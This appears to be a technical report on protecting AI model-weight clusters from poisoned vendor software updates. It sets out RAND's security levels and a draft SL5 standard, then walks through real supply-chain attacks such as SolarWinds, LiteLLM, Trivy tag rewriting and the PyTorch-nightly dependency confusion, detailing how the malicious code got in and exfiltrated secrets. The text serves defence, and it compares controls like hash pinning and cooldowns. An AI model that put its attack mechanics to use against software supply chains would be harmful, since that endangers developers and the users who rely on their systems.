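# Controlling vendor software updates into AI clusters that hold model weights

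## How vendor software reaches a cluster that holds model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They determine how the model answers, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's limits or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model.

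Developers keep model weights on clusters, which are large groups of servers called hosts. Each host has several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic. A weight-holding cluster is one that stores or uses the weights in readable form.

The AI developer wrote only a small part of the software on the cluster's machines. The rest comes from vendors, which here include open-source projects as well as companies. Vendors frequently publish new versions, and the developer has to install many of them because they fix security flaws. A poisoned release is a version that contains an attacker's code and arrives through the vendor's normal channel. The attacker doesn't need to break into the cluster, because the cluster's own staff will install the release.

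### The layers on a GPU host

| Layer | Typical contents | Access to weights in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Boot code; the controller for remote administration; code inside network cards and GPUs | Runs before or beneath the operating system. Some devices can read host memory directly, and GPU firmware controls the GPU's own memory |
| Operating system | The Linux kernel and its system services | The kernel can read the memory of every program |
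| GPU driver | A kernel module and its libraries | Part of it runs inside the kernel and sets up the GPU memory where the weights lie |
| Container runtime | The program that starts containers, which are applications bundled with their libraries | Usually has administrator ("root") rights on the host and can enter any container |
| Frameworks | PyTorch, Nvidia's CUDA libraries | Run in the program that loads the weights, and read them by design |
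| Packages | Often hundreds of smaller Python libraries | Once the program imports them, the same access as the framework |

Software higher in the table has more control over the machine, but the access in the bottom row is enough to steal weights. Python does not isolate the libraries in a program from one another, so a small package for formatting dates can read the same memory as PyTorch.

Most of these packages arrive without anyone choosing them. A dependency is software that other software needs to build or run. PyTorch depends on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and SymPy depends on mpmath, a library for high-precision arithmetic. An operator who installs PyTorch therefore also gets mpmath, a transitive dependency, and may never have heard of its maintainers.

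The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. According to TechInformed's summary, the guidance warns that AI systems rely on many libraries and tools, and that the drivers and firmware of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) add attack surface.

### From source code to host

Hash functions and digital signatures come up at every step. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing one byte of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest under a modern function such as SHA-256. The vendor computes a digital signature from the digest with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not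 that the bytes are harmless.

Here is the route of one new release of, say, a library for running models:

1. **Source.** The vendor's programmers change the code in a shared repository. An attacker can get in with a stolen account, or by joining the project. In 2024 it emerged that a contributor who had spent about two years earning trust at xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, had planted a backdoor in its releases.
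2. **Build.** A build server collects the source and its dependencies and turns them into an installable file. An attacker who controls this server can alter the file and leave the source clean.
3. **Signing.** The vendor signs the file, if it signs at all; many open-source packages come without a signature. A stolen key lets an attacker sign anything. RAND lists hundreds of pieces of malware whose makers used signing keys stolen from Microsoft.
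4. **Repository.** The vendor uploads the file to a public repository such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Someone with the vendor's password can upload a version that the vendor never made. Others register names one letter away from a popular package and wait for typing mistakes; a flood of such uploads led PyPI to suspend new accounts and projects briefly in 2024.
5. **Internal copy.** The AI developer downloads the file to a store of its own. An intruder in the office network could swap it there.
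6. **Host.** An update program, usually with root rights, installs the file. If a host can also fetch software straight from the internet, it bypasses whatever checks the developer runs on the internal copy.

A signature check on the host detects a file altered in the repository or the internal store. It doesn't help if an attacker compromised the source or the build, because the vendor then signs the malicious file.

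Every dependency also has its own source, build and repository, so the operator is exposed to the weakest of them. In 2018 an attacker added a malicious dependency to event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. According to RAND, it went undiscovered for nearly two months and 8 million downloads.

### SolarWinds

The standard example of a signed but malicious update is one to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside the company's network by September 2019. That autumn they added harmless test code to Orion builds, apparently to see whether anyone would notice, and nobody did.

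In February 2020 the attackers put the real backdoor in place. The security company CrowdStrike later analyzed the tool they had left on the build server. It detected when the compiler started building Orion, replaced one source file with a copy that contained the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. A programmer who read the source repository would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result like any other release and published it on 26 March 2020.

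On a customer's machine, the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks. It then looked up an internet address that encoded the name of the customer's network. The attackers used these lookups to choose their victims and sent further tools only to them. In June 2020 they removed their program from the build server. FireEye, a security firm, found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at the company and disclosed it on 13 December 2020, 262 days after its release.

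SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers then exploited, or about 0.6% of the recipients. That low ratio offers little reassurance to an AI developer, because the attackers chose their victims, and an attacker who wants model weights would choose the companies that have them. RAND notes that Microsoft, Intel and Cisco were among those affected, all of them suppliers to AI developers.

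A laboratory test of a few days would have shown no malicious behavior, because the backdoor would still have been dormant. This particular backdoor also needed internet access to be of any use, so it would have achieved nothing on a cluster host with no outside connection.

### Poisoned releases and ordinary vulnerabilities

An ordinary vulnerability is a mistake in the version that the hosts are already running, and the update removes it. With a poisoned release, the old version is clean and the update introduces the malicious code.

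Waiting to install a release gives others time to discover an attack if the release is poisoned, but if it fixes a known flaw, waiting leaves the hosts open to anyone who has read the announcement. RAND cites the breach of the password company LastPass, which began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer. The vendor had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

An operator cannot sort updates neatly into the two groups on the day they appear, because vendors send repairs and new features through the same channel, often in the same file. An attacker who controls a build can also poison an urgent security fix as easily as any other update. How long to wait depends on how long poisoned releases stay hidden on average and how much risk each day without a patch adds.

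### RAND's security levels

The same RAND study defines the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) usually used to judge how well weights are protected. Each level is defined by the strength of the attacker it should stop, and a developer at one level also meets the requirements of every level below. The study also lists 38 ways to steal weights and draws on interviews with more than 30 experts.

| Level | Attackers | Main rules on vendor software | Deadlines for updates |
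|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | Two weeks on corporate devices, a month in difficult or risky cases |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | The security team reviews each new vendor | Security updates within 7 days on personal devices, 21 days on production systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Keep an inventory of all software; use as little outside code as possible near the weights | Critical updates within 2 days on personal devices, 7 days on production systems |
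| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Run only programs on an approved list, with a thorough review before each addition; SLSA Level 3 for all software | None added |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Build all software internally or take it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community | None added |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public scheme for grading how well a vendor protects and documents its builds. RAND notes that a program can meet SLSA while its dependencies do not, so the developer has to verify the whole dependency tree separately. RAND also notes that SLSA offers no assurance against source tampering or a vendor who deliberately writes malicious code. SLSA would have been relevant to the compromise of the SolarWinds build server, but little help against the xz contributor.

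The table contains a conflict between fast installation and careful review that RAND does not resolve. Up to SL3, the developer must install updates increasingly quickly. SL4 keeps the seven-day deadline for critical fixes and adds a slow, careful review of software. RAND's wording leaves open whether a new version of an approved program needs a fresh review. If it does, the developer has to fit that review into the same seven days, for a large stack of software. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort.

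RAND presents the levels as rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### The draft standard for SL5

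The SL5 Task Force, a project of a non-profit organisation, aims to make it possible for US laboratories to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The page also acknowledges that current best practice falls short of SL5.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. It covers defence against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The defence starts with an air gap, meaning that no network connection links the developer's SL5 network to the outside. Inside that network, every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training and inference (running the finished model), sits in a smaller isolated zone called a Weight Enclave. Hardware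 limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that copying out the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. A poisoned release inside could still read the weights or sabotage a training run, but getting terabytes of weights out would be much harder.

The draft takes its form from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. It reprints NIST's text for each control and then adds guidance of its own, and the difference matters a good deal for software updates. Three entries bear on them directly:

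- **CM-7(5), authorised software.** NIST's text forbids every program that is not on an approved list. The draft adds that all code must pass testing and receive a signature before it enters an enclave, and it bans interactive coding there. Outside the enclaves, in confined environments, researchers and AI models may run code that has not had full human review.
- **SI-7(15), code authentication.** NIST requires a cryptographic check before installation. The draft applies it to all code on the accelerators in an enclave, down to the compiled routines for single mathematical operations. It also asks developers to stop an attacker from combining approved operations in a sequence that leaks data.
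- **SR-5(2), assessment before update.** NIST's text calls for an assessment of a system or component before selection, acceptance, modification or update. The draft's own addition covers only the testing of a sample of accelerators before the developer accepts them.

The draft sets firm rules for which code may run but gives almost no guidance on how to examine a vendor's new version before approving it. A signature requirement does not replace that guidance. If an operator had tested Orion for a week in the spring of 2020 and then signed it, the approved list would have contained the backdoor.

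The rest of the supply-chain guidance is mostly about hardware and about incoming data that could mislead AI models. One of the data rules, AC-4, may apply more broadly than intended. It requires everything from outside to wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening, and the accompanying guidance lists code and configuration files among the things to screen. That wording seems to cover Python packages.

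The gap is understandable because Thiergart and colleagues deliberately began with requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, and they intend to draw many other controls from existing government baselines. Rules for software updates can be added after a data centre is built. Until those rules exist, a developer that wants to follow the draft has to work out its own update procedure.

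### An example cluster

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 GPU hosts with eight GPUs each, 80,000 GPUs in all. Every host runs the same versions of the same vendor software and gets updates from one internal copy. These numbers are illustrative.

A host with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory. That is enough to hold a complete copy of a one-terabyte model, a size that some frontier models had reached by 2024, according to RAND. A poisoned release on a single host can therefore expose a full set of weights, and sending it to the whole cluster at once puts the attacker's code on 10,000 machines.

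Updates also take up computing time. If installing a new driver takes a host out of service for 15 minutes, the cluster loses 2,500 host-hours, or 20,000 GPU-hours, each time all its hosts are updated. Monthly updates would lose 240,000 GPU-hours a year, not counting the time people spend checking what each update contains.

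## Poisoned releases in machine-learning software

Between December 2022 and November 2026, attackers poisoned four well-known Python packages for machine learning, one of them twice. In four of these five attacks, the malicious code collected secrets such as passwords, access keys and tokens (strings that a program presents in place of a password). In the other, it mined cryptocurrency. Nobody has reported model weights stolen in any of these attacks, but a stolen key can give an attacker access to the storage that holds them.

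### PyTorch-nightly, December 2022

PyTorch publishes an unfinished build every night for people who want to try new features. In late 2022 this nightly build depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. The team had never registered the name on PyPI, the public Python package index, so an attacker was able to register it and upload a different package. Python's standard installer, pip, then fetched the attacker's package instead of the team's. This kind of attack, which security researchers call dependency confusion, required no stolen password or access to PyTorch's systems.

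The public package contained an extra program that ran when a script imported the library. The program gathered the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), SSH keys for logging in to other servers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out hidden in DNS queries, the lookups that translate internet names into addresses. Firewalls that block web traffic often let these lookups through, so a cluster host without web access could still have leaked data if it could look up outside names.

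The package stayed on PyPI from 25 to 30 December and had more than 2,300 downloads. PyTorch's stable releases did not use it. The PyTorch team then renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular package for recognising objects in images. Like most open-source projects, the package keeps its source on GitHub, which can also run a project's scripts automatically. GitHub calls these scripts workflows, and many projects use them to build and publish releases.

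One Ultralytics workflow started whenever an outsider proposed a change, and it ran with the project's own permissions. It pasted the name of the outsider's branch (a named working copy of the code) into a command line. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name was a command, and the workflow executed it. That let the attacker plant files in a cache that the release workflow used later, without changing the project's source code.

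This build produced version 8.3.41 on 4 December, with code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and ran it on the victim's processor. The maintainers published 8.3.42 as a fix, but they built it through the same poisoned pipeline, so it contained the same code. On 7 December the attacker published two more malicious versions, using a PyPI token that nobody had revoked after the first round.

The first malicious version was available for about 12 hours and the second for about one. The package had been downloaded roughly 60 million times in total by then, but there is no reliable count for the malicious versions. A miner is among the easiest payloads to notice because it keeps the processor busy. A program that copied one file and then stopped might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

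### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets programs call many AI companies' models through one interface. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

LiteLLM's build ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to an API token exposed through the compromised scanner. With the token, the attackers could upload releases to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

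Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attackers published version 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the altered file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the code whenever Python started. According to ITPro, the malware collected SSH keys, cloud tokens and secrets from Kubernetes, the software many operators use to distribute work over a cluster. It also tried to start a container with administrator rights on every machine in the cluster, and it could install a backdoor that repeatedly checked for more programs to run. On a GPU cluster managed with Kubernetes, one infected machine could therefore have given the malware access to all the others.

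The malware was clumsy, and Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found it after the package crashed inside his code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). The attackers seem to have expected a public warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

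PyPI quarantined both versions after 40 to 46 minutes, depending on the account. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of PyPI's records that found 46,996 downloads in that time. A single build server can download the same package many times a day, so this is not the number of victims. The same count found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made container) were not affected, because LiteLLM had fixed the exact versions of the image's dependencies (LiteLLM, 2026).

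In August the security firm Hudson Rock analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in this attack. The firm linked the data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project routed releases through a private repository, signed its container images, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. Seven months later, an attacker got a malicious version past all of these controls.

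*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and put the key on a list for revocation. But nobody revoked it, so it still worked for anyone who had already copied it.

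On 10 October the attacker used the key to log in to the tool and found a GitHub token in it. The tool needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had no limits on its use. GitHub didn't ask for a second login factor, because it issues such tokens after that check. The attacker then added workflows to throwaway branches that sent out the tokens of two more engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that this step took about two minutes, after which the attacker deleted the records of both runs.

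The attacker waited until 21 October before touching LiteLLM's release pipeline. They first tried to get a change to the pipeline approved in the normal way, but failed because very few people could approve it. They then used the owner's token to switch off branch protection, the GitHub setting that blocks unapproved changes, and pushed the change through. The change replaced the source repository BerriAI/litellm with Berri-AI/litellm, which the attacker controlled and whose name differs only by a hyphen.

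Normally, an engineer had to start a release and the account on the office laptop had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker held three engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. A two-person rule fails when one person controls both accounts, because it only checks that two accounts were used.

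LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. A customer who checked the signature would therefore have found it valid.

The malicious code was in Python's startup files. When Python starts, it reads every file ending in .pth in its package folder. These files tell Python where to find other packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". So the malware ran with every Python program in that environment, even one that never imported LiteLLM. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM advised users not to run pip until they had deleted the files by hand, because pip is also a Python program and even using it to remove the package would start the malware again. On a GPU host, malware from a package that someone installed but never used could therefore run inside the process that loads the weights.

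The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools. A separate part kept checking a file on GitHub for the address of more code to download and run. That would have let the attacker review the victims and send a weight-stealing program only to the interesting ones, much as the SolarWinds attackers did. The file was empty when researchers at the security firm Socket checked it on the day of the attack, according to Help Net Security.

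The poisoned LiteLLM package appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. An outside researcher reported it 27 minutes later, but PyPI did not quarantine it until 13:23, 104 minutes after publication. LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, when it was before dawn in California. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to that registry. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

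### Microsoft's Agent Framework, November 2026

Nobody outside Microsoft has explained how the attacker got into Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building AI agents. Researchers suspect the attacker used a compromised account with permission to publish, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026).

Version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI on 17 November 2026. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later. PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes. Both versions loaded the genuine code of version 1.26.0, so the toolkit worked normally and users had no reason to be suspicious.

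As with LiteLLM in October, the malware ran from a .pth file every time Python started. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that it read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes and copied credential files, including those for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The malware also requested new tokens from cloud services as the infected machine. Changing all the passwords on a machine does not cancel these tokens, so the victim also has to check what the machine itself is allowed to request. If a cluster host has permission to read weights from cloud storage, a token issued to that host would carry the same permission.

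TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour. That matches the 31 minutes that the first poisoned version was available. Adding the eight minutes for the second version gives nearly 190. Both figures assume that downloads continued at the usual rate.

Microsoft made the source repository private during its investigation, so outsiders could not use it to inspect the source code of a new version. In late November, Microsoft still couldn't say when the repository would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

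### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI has described two poisoned releases that reached its own systems in 2026. Both were JavaScript packages rather than machine-learning software.

Axios is a library for sending web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, attribute an attack on it to a North Korean group that tricked the maintainer into giving up control of an account. On 31 March the group published versions of Axios with an added dependency that installed a backdoor. The npm registry, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI, removed those versions within three hours.

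By then a workflow at OpenAI had downloaded and run version 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), this workflow was part of the signing process for its macOS applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. It had access to the signing certificate and the material for notarization, Apple's approval of software distributed outside the App Store. A thief with both could have passed off malware as an OpenAI application. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the workflow's steps ran, but replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

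OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow that relied on a mutable tag, a version name that its publisher can later point at different content. The workflow also had no cooldown, a rule against installing a release until it has been public for a set time.

About six weeks later, in May, one campaign infected more than 170 npm packages, including packages from TanStack, another open-source JavaScript project. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). From there the attackers got into some of the internal source-code repositories those employees could open, and took what the company calls limited credential material. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications, so the company had to replace certificates again.

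After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun phasing in new package settings, including a cooldown, but the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download.

The second statement again reports no evidence of access to user data or of compromised production systems or intellectual property. Neither statement mentions weights, though "intellectual property" presumably covers them. Both rely on the company's own investigation, which included an outside forensics firm. The malware ran in a signing workflow and on employee devices, and neither statement reports it on a machine that holds weights. But the May attack got from a laptop to internal source code in one step, so a developer who protects only the cluster is still exposed to attacks through the people who write software for it.

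### Which controls would have stopped these releases

The table tests four controls against the seven attacks:

- **Digest pin.** The operator records the digest of every file before the attack, including transitive dependencies, and installs nothing else. The protection lasts until someone updates the record.
- **Seven-day cooldown.** The operator installs nothing that has been public for less than seven days.
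- **Internal mirror.** All machines install from an internal store, which copies new public releases once a day without review. The percentages are simple arithmetic: the time a release was public, divided by 24 hours.
- **Source check.** Someone compares each package with the vendor's public source code.

The mirror avoids short attacks mostly by luck, and if it copies a malicious release, it keeps serving that release after PyPI has removed the original. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends a mirror that holds only approved versions. Such a mirror would have blocked any of the seven releases that the reviewer did not approve, so its value depends on how good the review is.

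The cooldown has the best record against these attacks, but someone discovered each of them within days. The SolarWinds backdoor went undiscovered for 262 days, longer than any cooldown an operator could tolerate.

| Case | Digest pin | Seven-day cooldown | Internal mirror, copied daily | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch-nightly | Yes: the digest of PyTorch's own file would not have matched | Yes: public for five days | No: public long enough for several daily copies | Yes: the real library's source lacked the extra program |
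| Ultralytics | Yes: an older version stays in place | Yes: the longest-lived version lasted about 12 hours | Roughly even odds | Yes: the attacker changed the build, not the source |
| LiteLLM, March | Yes: fixed versions protected LiteLLM's own Docker image | Yes: public for 46 minutes at most | Probably: 3% chance of copying it | Yes: GitHub had no matching release |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes, but the image tag "latest" led to the malicious build | Yes: 104 minutes on PyPI | Probably: 7% chance | Yes against the real repository; no if the checker took the address from the build record, which named the lookalike |
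| Agent Framework | Yes: version 1.26.0 was clean | Yes: public for 31 and 8 minutes | Probably: 3% chance | Unclear: Microsoft has not explained how the code got in, and closed the repository |
| Axios | Yes, if the pin covers Axios and not only the workflow that installs it | Yes: removed within three hours | Probably: 13% chance at most | Probably, if the checker also examines the added dependency |
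| TanStack | Probably: an earlier pin would keep the older version | Probably: OpenAI says its new settings, which include a cooldown, would have blocked it | Unclear: it depends on how long the package was public | Unclear: it depends on whether the attacker changed the source or only the package |

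## Pinning software by hash instead of by version name

Pinning by digest would have blocked most of the releases in the previous section, as long as the operator had recorded the digests before the attack. But most installations request a package by name rather than by digest, often with a range of acceptable versions, and accept whatever file the repository sends.

### From a version range to an exact file

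SymPy, which comes with PyTorch, accepts any version of mpmath from 1.1.0 up to, but not including, 1.4. When someone installs PyTorch, pip reads PyTorch's requirements, picks the newest SymPy they allow, reads SymPy's requirements, picks the newest mpmath they allow, and continues until nothing is missing. If two packages set different limits on the same library, pip tries older versions until it finds a combination that satisfies both, or fails. Programmers call this dependency resolution.

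The version installed depends on the date. If an attacker publishes a malicious mpmath 1.3.9 tonight, a fresh installation tomorrow gets it, even though nobody at the AI developer has changed anything. JavaScript's npm works similarly. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that "^8.3.5" accepts every version from 8.3.5 up to 9.0.0, and that npm writes this range by default when a programmer adds a package.

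A lockfile records every package selected in one dependency resolution, including transitive dependencies, with its exact version and usually the digest of each file. Later installations use this list instead of resolving versions again, but the installer has to be told to follow it. npm has a separate command for this, `npm ci`, which stops if the lockfile and the project's requirements don't match (Schneider, *Dependency cooldowns*, 2026).

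### A Python package

Debian's copy of pip's manual gives this example of a requirement with a digest:

```
FooProject == 1.2 --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
```

Pip downloads the file, computes its SHA-256 digest and compares it with these 64 characters. If the two differ, pip stops before installing anything from the file. The digest in the manual is that of the word "hello". The digest of "Hello", with a capital H, starts with 185f8db3 and has no recognisable similarity to the first.

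Many releases have separate files for different operating systems and Python versions, so a real entry often lists several digests. Pip accepts a file that matches any of them.

Pip doesn't require digests by default. According to PyPA's *Secure installs*, a digest on any one requirement turns on digest checking for the whole installation. Pip then rejects every package without a digest, so a forgotten transitive dependency causes an error instead of being installed unchecked.

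PyPI does not let publishers replace a file under an existing version number, so pinning an exact version already gives a good deal of protection. Pinning the hash also protects against someone who has broken into PyPI or the AI developer's own package store.

### A container image

A container image consists of layers, which are compressed archives of files. A short text file called the manifest lists the digest of each layer and of the image's configuration. The digest of the image is the digest of this manifest.

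The container runtime fetches the manifest and checks it against the pinned digest. It then fetches the layers and checks each one against the manifest. If an attacker changes one byte in one Python file, the layer's digest changes, so the manifest changes, and so does the image's digest. A single 64-character string therefore pins the system libraries, Python and every package in the image.

An operator can ask for an image by tag or by digest:

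```
litellm:main-stable
litellm@sha256:<64 characters>
```

The registry, the server that stores the images, records which manifest each tag points to, and the publisher can change that record. When attackers got into LiteLLM's release process in October, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious build from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, according to Help Net Security, so operators who had chosen "main-stable" out of caution were exposed as early as users of "latest".

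Tags also make it hard to know what a cluster is running. By default, Kubernetes checks the registry every time it starts a container tagged "latest", but for other tags it uses the copy already on the host. With "main-stable", a host that had the old image would have kept it, while a host with identical settings that joined the cluster during those 154 minutes would have downloaded the malicious one.

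### A build action

GitHub workflows can run scripts that other people have published, known as actions. An action is stored in a Git repository, which records each state of a project as a commit. The commit's identifier is a hash of the files, author, date, message and previous commit's identifier. A Git tag is a name that points to a commit, and anyone with sufficient rights to the repository can move it to another commit.

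```
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.34.2
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1
```

Most of these identifiers still use SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, but they had to construct both files together. Nobody has shown how to create a commit with the same digest as one that someone else has already made, so a pin still protects against substitution if the original commit was made honestly.

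### The rewritten Trivy tags

Attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026 through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. The company also publishes trivy-action, which runs the scanner inside a GitHub workflow. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when the attackers extracted an access token through a misconfigured workflow. The Trivy team disclosed that break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

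At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to move 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious commits. (Aqua's page elsewhere gives the number as 75, and the security firm Snyk counted 75 of 76.) They also moved all seven tags of a related action, setup-trivy, and published a malicious version (0.69.4) of the scanner itself.

The attackers made the new commits look old. For each tag, they took the latest code, replaced one file, and copied the author, dates and message from the tag's original commit, so a tag from 2021 still appeared to point to a commit from 2021. The forgery was detectable because the new commits lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had, and because a commit dated 2021 now had a parent commit from March 2026. But workflows don't check signatures or commit dates when they fetch an action.

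The replacement file was a 204-line script. Its first half collected secrets, partly by reading the memory of the process that ran the workflow. The second half was the genuine scanning code, so users saw the scan results they expected.

Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC the same day, although it also gives 05:40 the next morning as the end of the exposure for trivy-action. That is about 12 hours. The outcome for a workflow that ran during the evening of 19 March depended entirely on how it asked for the software:

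| What the workflow asked for | What it got |
|---|---|
| trivy-action by tag, 0.34.2 or older | Malicious code |
| trivy-action by a commit recorded before the attack | The genuine action |
| trivy-action by the tag 0.35.0 | The genuine action, because the attackers had not moved this tag |
| The newest version of the scanner | Malicious version 0.69.4, until its removal |
| Version 0.69.3 of the scanner | The genuine scanner |

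The users of trivy-action 0.34.2 had named an exact version, as many guides recommend, and that version was not new. A cooldown does not help against a moved tag, because it only delays new versions and moving a tag does not publish one. Tags of tj-actions had been moved in the same way a year earlier, and in June 2026 attackers moved 23 tags of another action, codfish/semantic-release-action, according to Schneider.

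Cleanup was also harder for users of tags. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) advises them to search their workflow logs from 19 and 20 March, because the tag in their configuration does not show which commit ran. Users who had pinned a full commit identifier could check the configuration instead.

In August 2025, GitHub introduced immutable releases as a partial remedy. Once a project turns on the feature and publishes a release, nobody can move or delete that release's tag. Aqua credits the feature in one place with protecting the 0.35.0 tag, but elsewhere says the attackers left this tag alone because it already pointed to the commit on which they had built the others. GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge next to the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers moved the tags first and then published immutable releases, which would have locked in the malicious versions. The badge shows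 that a tag can no longer move, but not whether someone moved it before it was locked.

### How often tags move

Most tags are moved for innocent reasons, such as when a maintainer fixes a mistake an hour after a release and reuses the version number. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) compared successive copies of public repositories in the Software Heritage archive, taken between 2016 and 2025. They found 626,008 moved tags, and in 68% of these cases the files themselves had changed, not just the description. The true number of moved tags is higher because the archive visits each repository only from time to time.

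Only 0.41% of the roughly 45 million repositories with tags had any altered tag, and most alterations were deletions. Popular projects were more likely to have altered tags.

Rapaport and colleagues also looked at Nixpkgs, a large collection of build instructions that records a digest for each source it downloads. When the researchers switched off the project's stored copies, seven packages failed to build from their original sources. In four cases the tag had disappeared, and in three the content no longer matched the digest. These failures are inconvenient but much better than silently building different code.

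### Checksum logs

A lockfile is vulnerable when a hash is first recorded, because the hash comes from whatever file the server sent that day. If an intruder in the repository sent one AI developer a special version, the lockfile would record that version's hash and every later check would pass. Pip's default behavior doesn't prevent this, because pip gets the expected hash from the same index that provides the file's location.

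Go, the language Kubernetes and Docker are written in, has a public log of package checksums, which Google has run since 2019. When someone first requests a version of a public Go package, the log server downloads that version, computes its digest and permanently adds the digest to the log. When Go's installer downloads a version that the project's own checksum file doesn't list, it looks up the digest in the log and rejects the download if its digest doesn't match.

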